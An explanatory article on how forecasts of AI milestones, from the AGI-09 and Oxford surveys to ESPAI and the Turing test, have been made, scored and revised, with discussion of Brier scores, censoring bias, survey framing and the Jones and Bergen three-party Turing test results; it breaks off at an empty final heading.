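# How Expected Dates for AI Milestones Have Changed Since 2010, and What the Errors Say About Forecasting AI

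## What a milestone forecast is and how it is scored

An AI milestone forecast is a prediction of when an AI system will first do a stated task, such as winning at a certain game, passing an exam or folding laundry. Surveys have collected many such forecasts since about 2010. They include the AGI-09 survey, of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run among published AI researchers since 2016. Many of the dates have now passed, so people can compare the forecasts with what happened. They are interested in doing so mostly because they want to know when machines will match humans in general. Nobody has a track record on that question, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that forecasters have to show their accuracy on smaller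 questions that resolve sooner.

AI in 2010 consisted of separate, narrow programs. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, were a minority approach. Communications of the ACM later wrote that the field had earlier regarded them with skepticism, "if not outright derision". No program could converse freely. The chatbot A.L.I.C.E. had won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like program, three times, but it worked by matching patterns in what the user typed, and a casual user could often expose it within a short conversation.

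### The task, the criteria and the date

A milestone is a task or test stated clearly enough that observers can date the first success by an AI system. A forecast about it includes the task, a date or probability, and the criteria for deciding whether a system has done it, which cause most of the problems.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows how a milestone's wording determines what counts as reaching it. For the laundry milestone, a machine had to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. For StarCraft 2, a strategy video game, it had to beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. Without the video requirement, a program that reads the game's internal data would also count, which is arguably a different and easier task.

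The 2016 survey also asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. That wording keeps commercial decisions out of the forecast, but outsiders have to guess whether a lab could have done something it didn't do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a similar survey from 2019, which changed the criterion to "achieved and made public" so that anyone could check it. Because a task becomes feasible before anyone achieves it, or at the same time, researchers must have changed their minds if the 2019 date for a task is earlier than the 2016 date. If the 2019 date is later, they may only have been allowing for the delay between a lab being able to do the task and doing it.

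Resolution is the decision, under the stated criteria, about whether the event has happened, and even careful people disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues counted the 2016 milestone on Atari games as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the standard human benchmark. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 survey for the think tank Rethink Priorities, marked the same milestone as still unmet in February 2023. The original question called for beating professional game testers on *all* Atari games, and the benchmark includes 57 of them, so there is room for both readings. Levermore was also uncertain about the total, estimating that 10 of 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

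Forecasts are easier to score when the target is measured on an accepted scale. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in a research agenda also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, cite an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Kasparov in 1997. Chess had an accepted numerical scale for rating both humans and programs. "Human-level AI", the target that most forecasters have chosen, has no such scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) states that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is operational and the observations along the way are comparable.

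### Two ways to ask for a date

A surveyor can ask for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, such as 50%, or for the chance that it will happen by a given year, such as 2040. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings, and gives each to half of its respondents. A person with one settled opinion would give answers that fit the same probability curve under either framing.

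People give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report this effect for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In their 2023 survey, respondents asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The effect also appears for small tasks. Levermore notes that in 2016, researchers gave a median of ten years until an even chance that AI could write a top-forty song, but others asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Nobody has a firm explanation, but the form of the question alone can produce an error of several years.

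Respondents usually give three points each, such as the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's points, then average the curves. The median forecast, for one person or a group, is the year when the curve crosses 50%.

Fitting a curve to a respondent's answers can change the forecast. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the curves used have only two adjustable parameters, so they generally cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned that into 99.98%. Across the 2023 survey, replacing these curves with more flexible ones moved the group result only slightly. Adamczewski's more important criticism is that reporting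 the median year alone hides nearly all of the uncertainty. The 2023 curve for HLMI crossed 20% in 2031 and did not cross 80% until 2110.

### Four measures, with invented numbers

Suppose a group made forecasts in 2010 about four tasks, and someone scores them at the end of 2020. Every number in this table is invented.

| Task | Median forecast | Chance given for "by end of 2020" (p) | First done | Signed error | (p − o)² |
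|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe a phone call | 2018 | 0.6 | 2016 | −2 | 0.16 |
| Win a board game | 2025 | 0.3 | 2016 | −9 | 0.49 |
| Load a dishwasher | 2017 | 0.7 | not yet | unknown | 0.49 |
| Write a prize-winning novel | 2040 | 0.1 | not yet | unknown | 0.01 |

Signed error is the actual year minus the median forecast year, so a negative number means the milestone came early. The measure is easy to grasp, but a nine-year miss gets the same score whether the forecaster was nearly certain or had hardly any idea.

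The percentile of the outcome corrects for that. It is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the date it did. If the group had put 15% on a board-game win by 2016, the outcome falls at the 15th percentile, which is earlier than expected but not very surprising. Over many independent milestones, a good forecaster's outcomes should spread evenly across the percentiles, with about a tenth of them below the 10th. When the forecast is of a test score at a fixed date, fast progress lands at a *high* percentile instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this kind of result when it cites Jacob Steinhardt's finding that AI results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell in "the far right tail" of the predictions.

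Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them occur. Four tasks are far too few to test this, but as a crude check, the probabilities in the table add up to 1.7 expected successes and two happened, which looks fine.

The group does worse on the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all events, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The group's score over the four events is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The group expected about the right number of successes but gave its high probabilities to the wrong tasks.

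*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasters, who could otherwise improve their marks by stating something they did not believe. (The original version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain".) If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the stated forecast, and it is zero when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

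Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21. Stretching all their dates by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened it to about 0.27, and shrinking them by the same factor to 0.29. Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well. That seems a little generous, because 10 of the 32 milestones were met, and a forecaster who had said 31% for every task would also have scored about 0.21. But nobody in 2016 knew that 31% was the right figure, and the experts did have some sense of which tasks would come sooner, since the score rose to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks. Levermore also rounded most of their probabilities down to the nearest one stated, which probably worsened their score. The score also depends on how the scorer judges whether each milestone was met. In the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert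 Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore reports that changing the decision on two milestones moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

A Brier score for a fixed deadline also ignores how narrowly a forecast missed, a weakness Zhang and colleagues describe as the close call. If a system does the task one week after the deadline, a forecaster who gave a 90% chance of meeting it scores as badly as if the task had taken another century. Asking forecasters for a probability distribution over dates avoids this.

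### Why a young record makes forecasters look too slow

Only two tasks in the invented table have a signed error, and their average of −5.5 years makes it look as if the group badly underestimated AI. The average leaves out the dishwasher task, which is already overdue with an error of at least +4, because nobody knows its date yet. If that task were achieved in 2030 and the novel in 2045, the four errors would be −2, −9, +13 and +5. Their average would be +1.75, meaning that the group was slightly too optimistic.

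Censoring is the lack of arrival dates for milestones not yet reached. It is most severe soon after a survey, when only milestones reached early have dates.

The 2016 survey is a real example of this. Zhang and colleagues counted two of its milestones as reached by January 2022. A program beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the respondents' median forecast, and the Atari result came more than 13 years before the median of late 2033. By signed error alone, the respondents were much too cautious. But Zhang and colleagues also added up the respondents' probabilities for all the survey's milestones, including those still open, and found that they had expected 3.92 to be reached by January 2022. The actual count was lower, though the difference is within the margin of chance, and part of it may come from comparing forecasts of feasibility with public achievements.

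Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, isolated the effect by simulating a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability that each of 100,000 random events would happen by its own deadline. Lehmann checked the forecasts at ten points in time, counting only the events whose outcomes were known by then. The forecast probabilities looked too low at every check until the last, when every deadline had passed and they matched the outcomes.

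Lehmann found the same bias on Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts. In a sample of 2,018 resolved events, only 35 had resolved early and had deadlines that were still in the future. Including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion can be far larger in a survey about AI over the next half-century, because nearly every question is still open.

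Scoring every forecast about a date that has already passed, whether or not the milestone had arrived by then, avoids the bias from censoring. If more milestones arrived by that date than the forecast probabilities add up to, censoring cannot explain the difference.

### When one system reaches several milestones

Milestones are also often not separate tests of the forecaster, although counting them assumes they are. Of the ten that Levermore judged met, four were writing simple Python code, answering factual questions, answering open-ended questions, and answering questions with no settled answer. A single large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can attempt all four. A forecaster who failed to foresee such models would get all four dates wrong because of that one mistake.

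Outcomes are correlated when they tend to happen or fail together, and this can greatly change the chance that they all happen. Suppose ten milestones each have a true chance of 30%, and a forecaster gives 30% for each. If the milestones are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.3^10, or about six in a million, so the forecaster would look wrong if they all did. If all ten depend on one invention and happen or fail together, that chance is 30%, so seeing all ten happen is not very surprising even though the forecasts were well calibrated.

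Real cases lie between independence and perfect correlation. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r, then by a standard formula n outcomes are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent tests. Ten milestones with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent tests.

Surveying more people does not correct an error they all share. If thousands of researchers overlook the same invention, their forecasts will all be wrong by about the same number of years. Grace and colleagues had nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, and the margin of error around their group curve was narrower. They explain that the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but the respondents did not agree with each other any more than before.

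## What experts and the public expected around 2010

In March 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel carried out a survey at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Only a small part of the AI field was working on AGI at the time. The three researchers described the results first in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), and then in a paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011).

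### The AGI-09 survey

Eleven of the 21 respondents worked or studied at universities, and six of those were PhD students. Another six respondents led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The other two were a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. They answered on paper and not anonymously, and nobody knows how many people declined.

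The surveyors adapted a questionnaire that climate researchers had used to get experts' judgments about airborne particles. For each milestone, respondents gave their best guess of the year AI would reach it, and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of that happening. *AGI-09 Survey* (AI Impacts, 2014) treats the best guess as the 50% date, which seems to fit all but one respondent's answers.

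There were four milestones. The first was passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and has to tell a machine from a human. The others were matching a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level altogether. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, give the journal article's median dates for three of them:

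| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a third-grade pupil | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Do Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

AI Impacts lists the same three dates for the Turing test, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the same 50% dates for all three milestones. The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as the others. Most also thought a huge increase in funding would make little difference to the dates.

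The 10% dates are the same for tasks as different as passing a primary-school exam and doing Nobel-quality science, which is a little odd. Rounding may explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that people in their own poll tended to answer in whole decades, and in 2009 the first such date more than a year away was 2020.

The wording of the milestones was also ambiguous. When some respondents asked which Turing test the surveyors meant, the surveyors told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. Goertzel and colleagues describe the third-grade milestone in the magazine as solving problems as well as a pupil does, while AI Impacts describes it as passing an online third-grade test. A program could plausibly pass the test without being able to solve problems as well as a pupil.

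### Why respondents disagreed about the order

Baum and colleagues suggested that someone who takes human development as a guide would expect AI to manage social conversation long before Nobel-level science, since children learn to talk years before they could do research. Many respondents didn't expect this order, and the surveyors were "somewhat surprised" at the orderings they got.

Some respondents expected the Turing test to be harder than Nobel-quality work. One argued that both need the same types of intelligence, but that a machine taking the test "additionally needs to fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies", such as irrationality and emotion. Another pointed out that a machine more intelligent than its judge would have to hide it.

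A third respondent made the related argument that a developer who wanted a useful machine would have no good reason to spend money on imitating human traits that get in the way of scientific work, such as getting bored, losing track of a task and thinking about sex. This is a reason to expect the Turing test to be passed late even if it isn't especially difficult, because a milestone's date depends on whether anyone tries to reach it.

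The argument about faking applies best to a machine whose designers first build a powerful reasoner and then have to disguise it as human. In 2009 it was easy to overlook the possibility of a program that learns by imitating human writing. The argument is much weaker for such a program, because it picks up human habits without anyone adding them.

The respondent who made the argument about motive later explained it in a blog post, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). The respondent had assumed judges who understood psychiatry, brain function and AI well enough to expose a machine quickly, which is a much harder test than an hour of ordinary conversation. Respondents therefore probably disagreed about difficulty at least partly because they had different tests in mind.

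One expert thought the school milestone might come first because advances in language processing could produce a program that passed the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". This respondent recognized that a test can measure different things in children and machines. When a nine-year-old passes a third-grade exam, the result is good evidence of the child's general abilities because we already know what nine-year-olds are like.

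The medians in the table don't show most of this disagreement. Suppose one person expects Nobel-quality science in 2025 and a Turing-test pass in 2040, a second expects the science in 2048 and the pass in 2050, and a third expects the science in 2045 and the pass in 2030. The median dates are 2045 for the science and 2040 for the pass, the same as in the real survey, although two of the three people expect the science first.

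Because the survey had only 21 respondents, small differences in its percentages also mean very little. For example, 42% expected a Turing-test pass in ten to twenty years and 38% expected third-grade ability in that time, a difference of one person. According to the blog post, this difference may have arisen because ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users, had given people too low an opinion of the test.

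### The Oxford poll and Watson

On 16 January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants at a conference on machine intelligence run by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They got 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in other computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in fields from neuroscience to literature.

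The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Their median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

Individual answers varied widely. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. One person's 90% date was the year 10,000. Two respondents implied that human-level AI was impossible, and three more put the chance that it would ever arrive between 50% and 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the medians from the remaining responses, so the medians for the whole group would probably have been somewhat later than the published ones, especially at 90%.

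The poll also asked how likely Watson, a computer system IBM had built to play *Jeopardy!*, was to win a televised match against the show's two most successful champions. The match was only weeks away, so people could soon check the forecast. *Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show that relies on general knowledge and puns. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and buzzed in when it rated one likely enough to be correct. The median estimate of its chance of winning was 64.5%, with a range from 30% to 90%.

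Watson won easily, finishing with $77,147 against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter (PBS, *Watson wins computer beats human trivia champs*, 2011). A forecast of 64.5% gets a Brier score of 0.13, which is better than a forecast of 50% would have scored. One event is far too little to judge calibration, but the forecast looks reasonable given what people knew. Watson had won about two-thirds of its earlier test matches against human players, and Associated Press (2011) had reported three days before the poll that Watson had beaten Jennings and Rutter in a practice round.

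The games aired in mid-February, but the producers had taped them on 14 January, two days before the Oxford group made its forecasts, and those present kept the result secret. Associated Press (2011) mentioned the January taping in a later story. One respondent wrote on the poll form that Watson had already won. This was true, but Sandberg and Bostrom marked it as a mistake, saying that the person had confused a training match with the real one.

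Knowledge of computing gave no obvious advantage on this question. Philosophers had the lowest median, at 50%, and people from general academia and business had the highest, at 70%, but the groups were so small that these differences could have been due to chance.

### Milestones that would put human-level AI within five years

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked whether respondents could think of any milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within the next five years. None of the 24 published answers was winning a quiz show. Several named difficult intellectual work:

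- winning a debate in the style of the Oxford Union, a formal debating society
- AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones
- an AI that writes the world's best chess program
- an AI researcher at human level that is itself an AI

Ten of the answers involved animals (mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and apes) or brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in enough detail to run them on a computer. Others named the intelligence of a toddler or of a seven- or eight-year-old. These respondents seem to have expected AI to approach human ability in roughly the order that animals evolved or children develop, a view that some AGI-09 respondents rejected.

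Two respondents accepted the Turing test as a sign, one of them only if the machine could also show logical, creative and critical thinking. Two couldn't name any milestone with confidence, and one thought AI had already passed it.

Each of these answers contains a forecast that others could, in principle, score. If an AI meets the milestone and human-level AI hasn't arrived five years later, the respondent was wrong. But most of the answers didn't include criteria for judging when the milestone had been met. Winning a debate is a fairly clear milestone, but there is no agreed test for "ape level machine intelligence", so two careful people could date it decades apart.

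### AI@50 and the survey of 2012–13

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark 50 years since the summer project that gave the field its name. The organisers polled participants but did not publish the results, which Müller and Bostrom later obtained from them. One question was when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "more than 50 years" and another 50 for "never". The other 23 votes were for dates by 2056.

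The AI@50 voters may have been much more sceptical than the AGI-09 group, but they were also asked a much more demanding question. In *AI@50 Survey*, AI Impacts relays the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have read "every aspect" of intelligence as including consciousness.

Another question from the same day supports the second warning. Participants voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 110 voters, 51 (46%) chose a date within 50 years, and only 14% chose "never", compared with 41% on the other question. Understanding how to build something isn't the same as building it, and the voters were not exactly the same people. Still, the difference suggests that the phrase about every aspect of intelligence led many people to choose "never"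 even though they were not hostile to the general idea.

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey between late 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it provoked resistance. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the same name for a stricter standard that covers every task. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should have explained whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in.

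They wrote to four groups and received 170 replies from about 549 people. The table gives each group's median dates for HLMI.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
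| 100 highly cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall 50% date of 2040 is eight to ten years earlier than the date for any group except the AGI conferences. People from those conferences had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers, which pulled the overall date towards theirs. The highly cited authors' date of 2050 is a better guide to what established AI researchers thought in 2013, though it comes from only 29 people.

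When Müller and Bostrom calculated these dates, they also left out respondents who ticked "never". This hardly affects the 50% date, for which seven people did so, but 28 of the 170 respondents (16.5%) said the chance would never reach 90%. Counting those 28 answers as later than any year given puts the median at about the 60th percentile of the answers that gave a year, so the median date for a 90% chance was probably later than 2075.

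People who thought the subject was misguided may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". To check for this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by personal email. Three then responded. One, from the philosophy conference, gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median. The other two, from the group of highly cited authors, gave dates earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three responses were too few to provide much evidence.

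### What the public expected

In April 2010, the Pew Research Center and *Smithsonian* magazine ran a telephone poll of 1,546 American adults about life in 2050. Interviewers asked whether computers would definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not be able to "carry on a conversation just like a human being" within the next 40 years. According to Pew's *Life in 2050* (2010), 81% expected this to happen, with 28% answering "definitely" and 53% "probably". Only 5% said it definitely would not happen.

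Pew asked 779 people this question, about half of its sample, so the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points. That is still far more precise than any of the expert polls. Pew also drew a national sample and weighted it to match the population, while the expert polls relied on whoever came to a conference or answered an email.

Pew described the result as a forecast that computers would pass the Turing test, but the interviewers' question was vague and didn't mention a test or a judge. Some respondents may have imagined a computer that could chat about the weather, and others one that nobody could ever tell from a human.

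Talking computers ranked third among the 28 events on Pew's list, at 81%, behind a female president (89%) and most Americans having to work into their seventies (86%). This ranking is decent evidence that Americans found conversational computers more believable than most other technologies, including a cure for cancer (71%). The 81% figure is weaker evidence of how confident any of them were, because it was easy to answer "probably". In the same survey, 41% of the public expected Jesus Christ to return by 2050, and 31% expected an asteroid to hit the Earth.

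### Comparing the groups

The expert polls look more alike than they are when only their middle dates appear side by side.

| Poll | Answers | What AI had to do | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | after 2056, or never | over 50 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Do Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 36 |
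| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | Replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| Highly cited authors, 2013 | 29 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2050 | 37 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their respondents were somewhat more pessimistic than the AGI-09 group. The Oxford dates were later, but the Oxford definition covered scientific creativity as well as social skills, so AGI-09's milestone of Nobel-quality science is arguably a closer match for it than the Turing test is. The gap between the Oxford date and the date for that milestone is only five years, while the middle half of the Oxford answers spanned 40 years.

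Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Even if the 21 AGI-09 respondents had been a random sample of some larger group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's median would run from about the sixth-earliest answer to the sixth-latest, a range that includes about half of the answers. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The best evidence on self-selection comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey, because all four groups answered the same question. People at AGI conferences gave a 50% date about a decade earlier than the others, as one would expect, since few people attend a conference on building general AI if they think it is centuries away. In an email poll after the 2011 AGI conference, nearly half of 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030, although each could define AGI as they liked (AI Impacts, *AGI-11 survey*).

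The polls' similar dates are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the same people were involved. Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between the AGI-09 and Oxford groups. AI Impacts found that the median date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050 in every comparable survey before the 2016 ESPAI. In that survey, published AI researchers gave 2056 or later in answer to a very similar question. The change of respondents is a likely reason for the later dates, though its effect can't be separated from that of the change in definition.

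Pew's 81% is a share of people, while the experts' 50% is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show that the public was more optimistic. A straight line between the AGI-09 group's 50% date of 2040 and its 90% date of 2075 gives a chance of about 61% that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2050. Anyone who believed that could have told Pew's interviewer that it would "probably" happen, so if every American had shared the AGI-09 group's view, Pew might have reported 100%.

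Experts may not have had much of an advantage over non-experts in predicting when AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) could not distinguish experts' past predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The median dates in the polls around 2010 were further off, perhaps because polls include people who would never have volunteered a prediction in public.

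## The Turing test: forecasts, results and changing definitions

Forecasts about the Turing test begin with the paper that introduced it, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to decide which is the person. Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), the test has long been the most widely recognized criterion for machine intelligence.

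### Turing's forecast for 2000

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Random guessing would be right half the time, so his prediction could hold even if interrogators identified the machine more often than not. He didn't call 70% a pass mark, though other people later used it as one.

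He also predicted that the computer would have about a billion binary digits of memory, some 6,000 times the capacity of the machine then running at Manchester. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a good home computer in 2000, so the hardware forecast was accurate. Software fell well short of his forecast. The best-known chatbots of 2000 still worked by matching patterns in what the user typed.

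In the same passage, Turing predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Turing left out many details of the test, including who the interrogators should be. The American technology entrepreneurs Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil had to specify these details when they made a $20,000 bet, with the winnings going to charity. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the test by 2029, and Kurzweil that one would.

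*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

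The ranking requirement is stricter than it looks. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it in only 9 out of 16 trials on average. A session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass all three in a three-trial session, a perfect imitator would meet the ranking requirement about 18% of the time. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member has to settle such details.

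Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that computers can't have human experiences because they have no bodies, senses or feelings, and that a smart judge could expose one by asking about such experiences. Kurzweil expected a machine to acquire much of its knowledge by reading, but Kapor thought that most knowledge of physical and emotional experience is never written down, so a machine couldn't get it from books. He did allow that a computer might win *Jeopardy!*, which Watson did nine years later.

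Kurzweil replied that people can express the whole range of human thought in writing and that a competent judge can jump from one subject to another. He argued that a machine would therefore need fully human intelligence to pass a properly designed test, and that tricks would not be enough. He expected computing hardware to match the brain before 2020. He thought the software would come from studying how the brain works, using scanners the size of blood cells, and that once a machine had basic language skills it could read all human literature.

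Developers of large language models trained their models on text without the brain scans that Kurzweil expected to come first. He may therefore win the bet even though he was wrong about the method. Kapor had singled out learning from text, the method that worked, as hopeless.

### The 2014 claim

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. Knibbs reported in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet* that the standard was fooling more than 30% of the judges in five-minute conversations. That threshold comes from treating Turing's prediction, that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification, as a pass mark.

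The program, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, fooled 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London, the minimum needed to pass. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds that it had fooled judges 29% of the time in a 2012 contest, so only a small difference in score separated a failure from a historic success.

Goostman's programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* describes a blog post in which Kurzweil made this complaint. His objection deserves some weight because he stood to win the bet. He had predicted in an earlier book that people would make such claims prematurely and that knowledgeable observers would debunk them.

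### The Jones and Bergen experiments

The first strong evidence of a pass came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego released a preprint describing two experiments with five-minute conversations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in May 2026 and added a third experiment with 15-minute conversations.

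Jones and Bergen used the three-party design from Turing's paper, in which an interrogator talks to two witnesses, knows that exactly one is a machine, and can compare them directly. Many earlier experiments had only two parties, with an interrogator talking to one witness and judging whether it was human. Interrogators in a two-party test can compare the witness only with their own idea of a person, and they may call nearly everyone human. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

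The five-minute experiments had 284 participants: 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats on a split screen and could send messages of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies because instant answers would have given it away. After five minutes, or earlier if they wished, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games. Another 205 people took part in the 15-minute experiment, which brought the total to nearly 500 participants.

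The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. If interrogators can't tell the machine from the human, it should be about 50%.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
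| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are OpenAI language models, and LLaMa-3.1-405B is Meta's. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check whether participants were guessing at random, which would also produce a win rate of about 50%. The same participants picked out the human most of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which suggests they were not.

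The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.5 than for LLaMa. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance in both groups. LLaMa passed in the weaker sense that Jones and Bergen couldn't show it did worse than the humans. Students chose it in 49 of 108 games, and with so few games, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 55%.

The results also show how undemanding Turing's 70% was. A machine meets that standard with a win rate of 30%, which some people treat as a pass mark. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of it among the Prolific participants. Some of them, including one who wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude," chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to.

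### What the persona prompt changed

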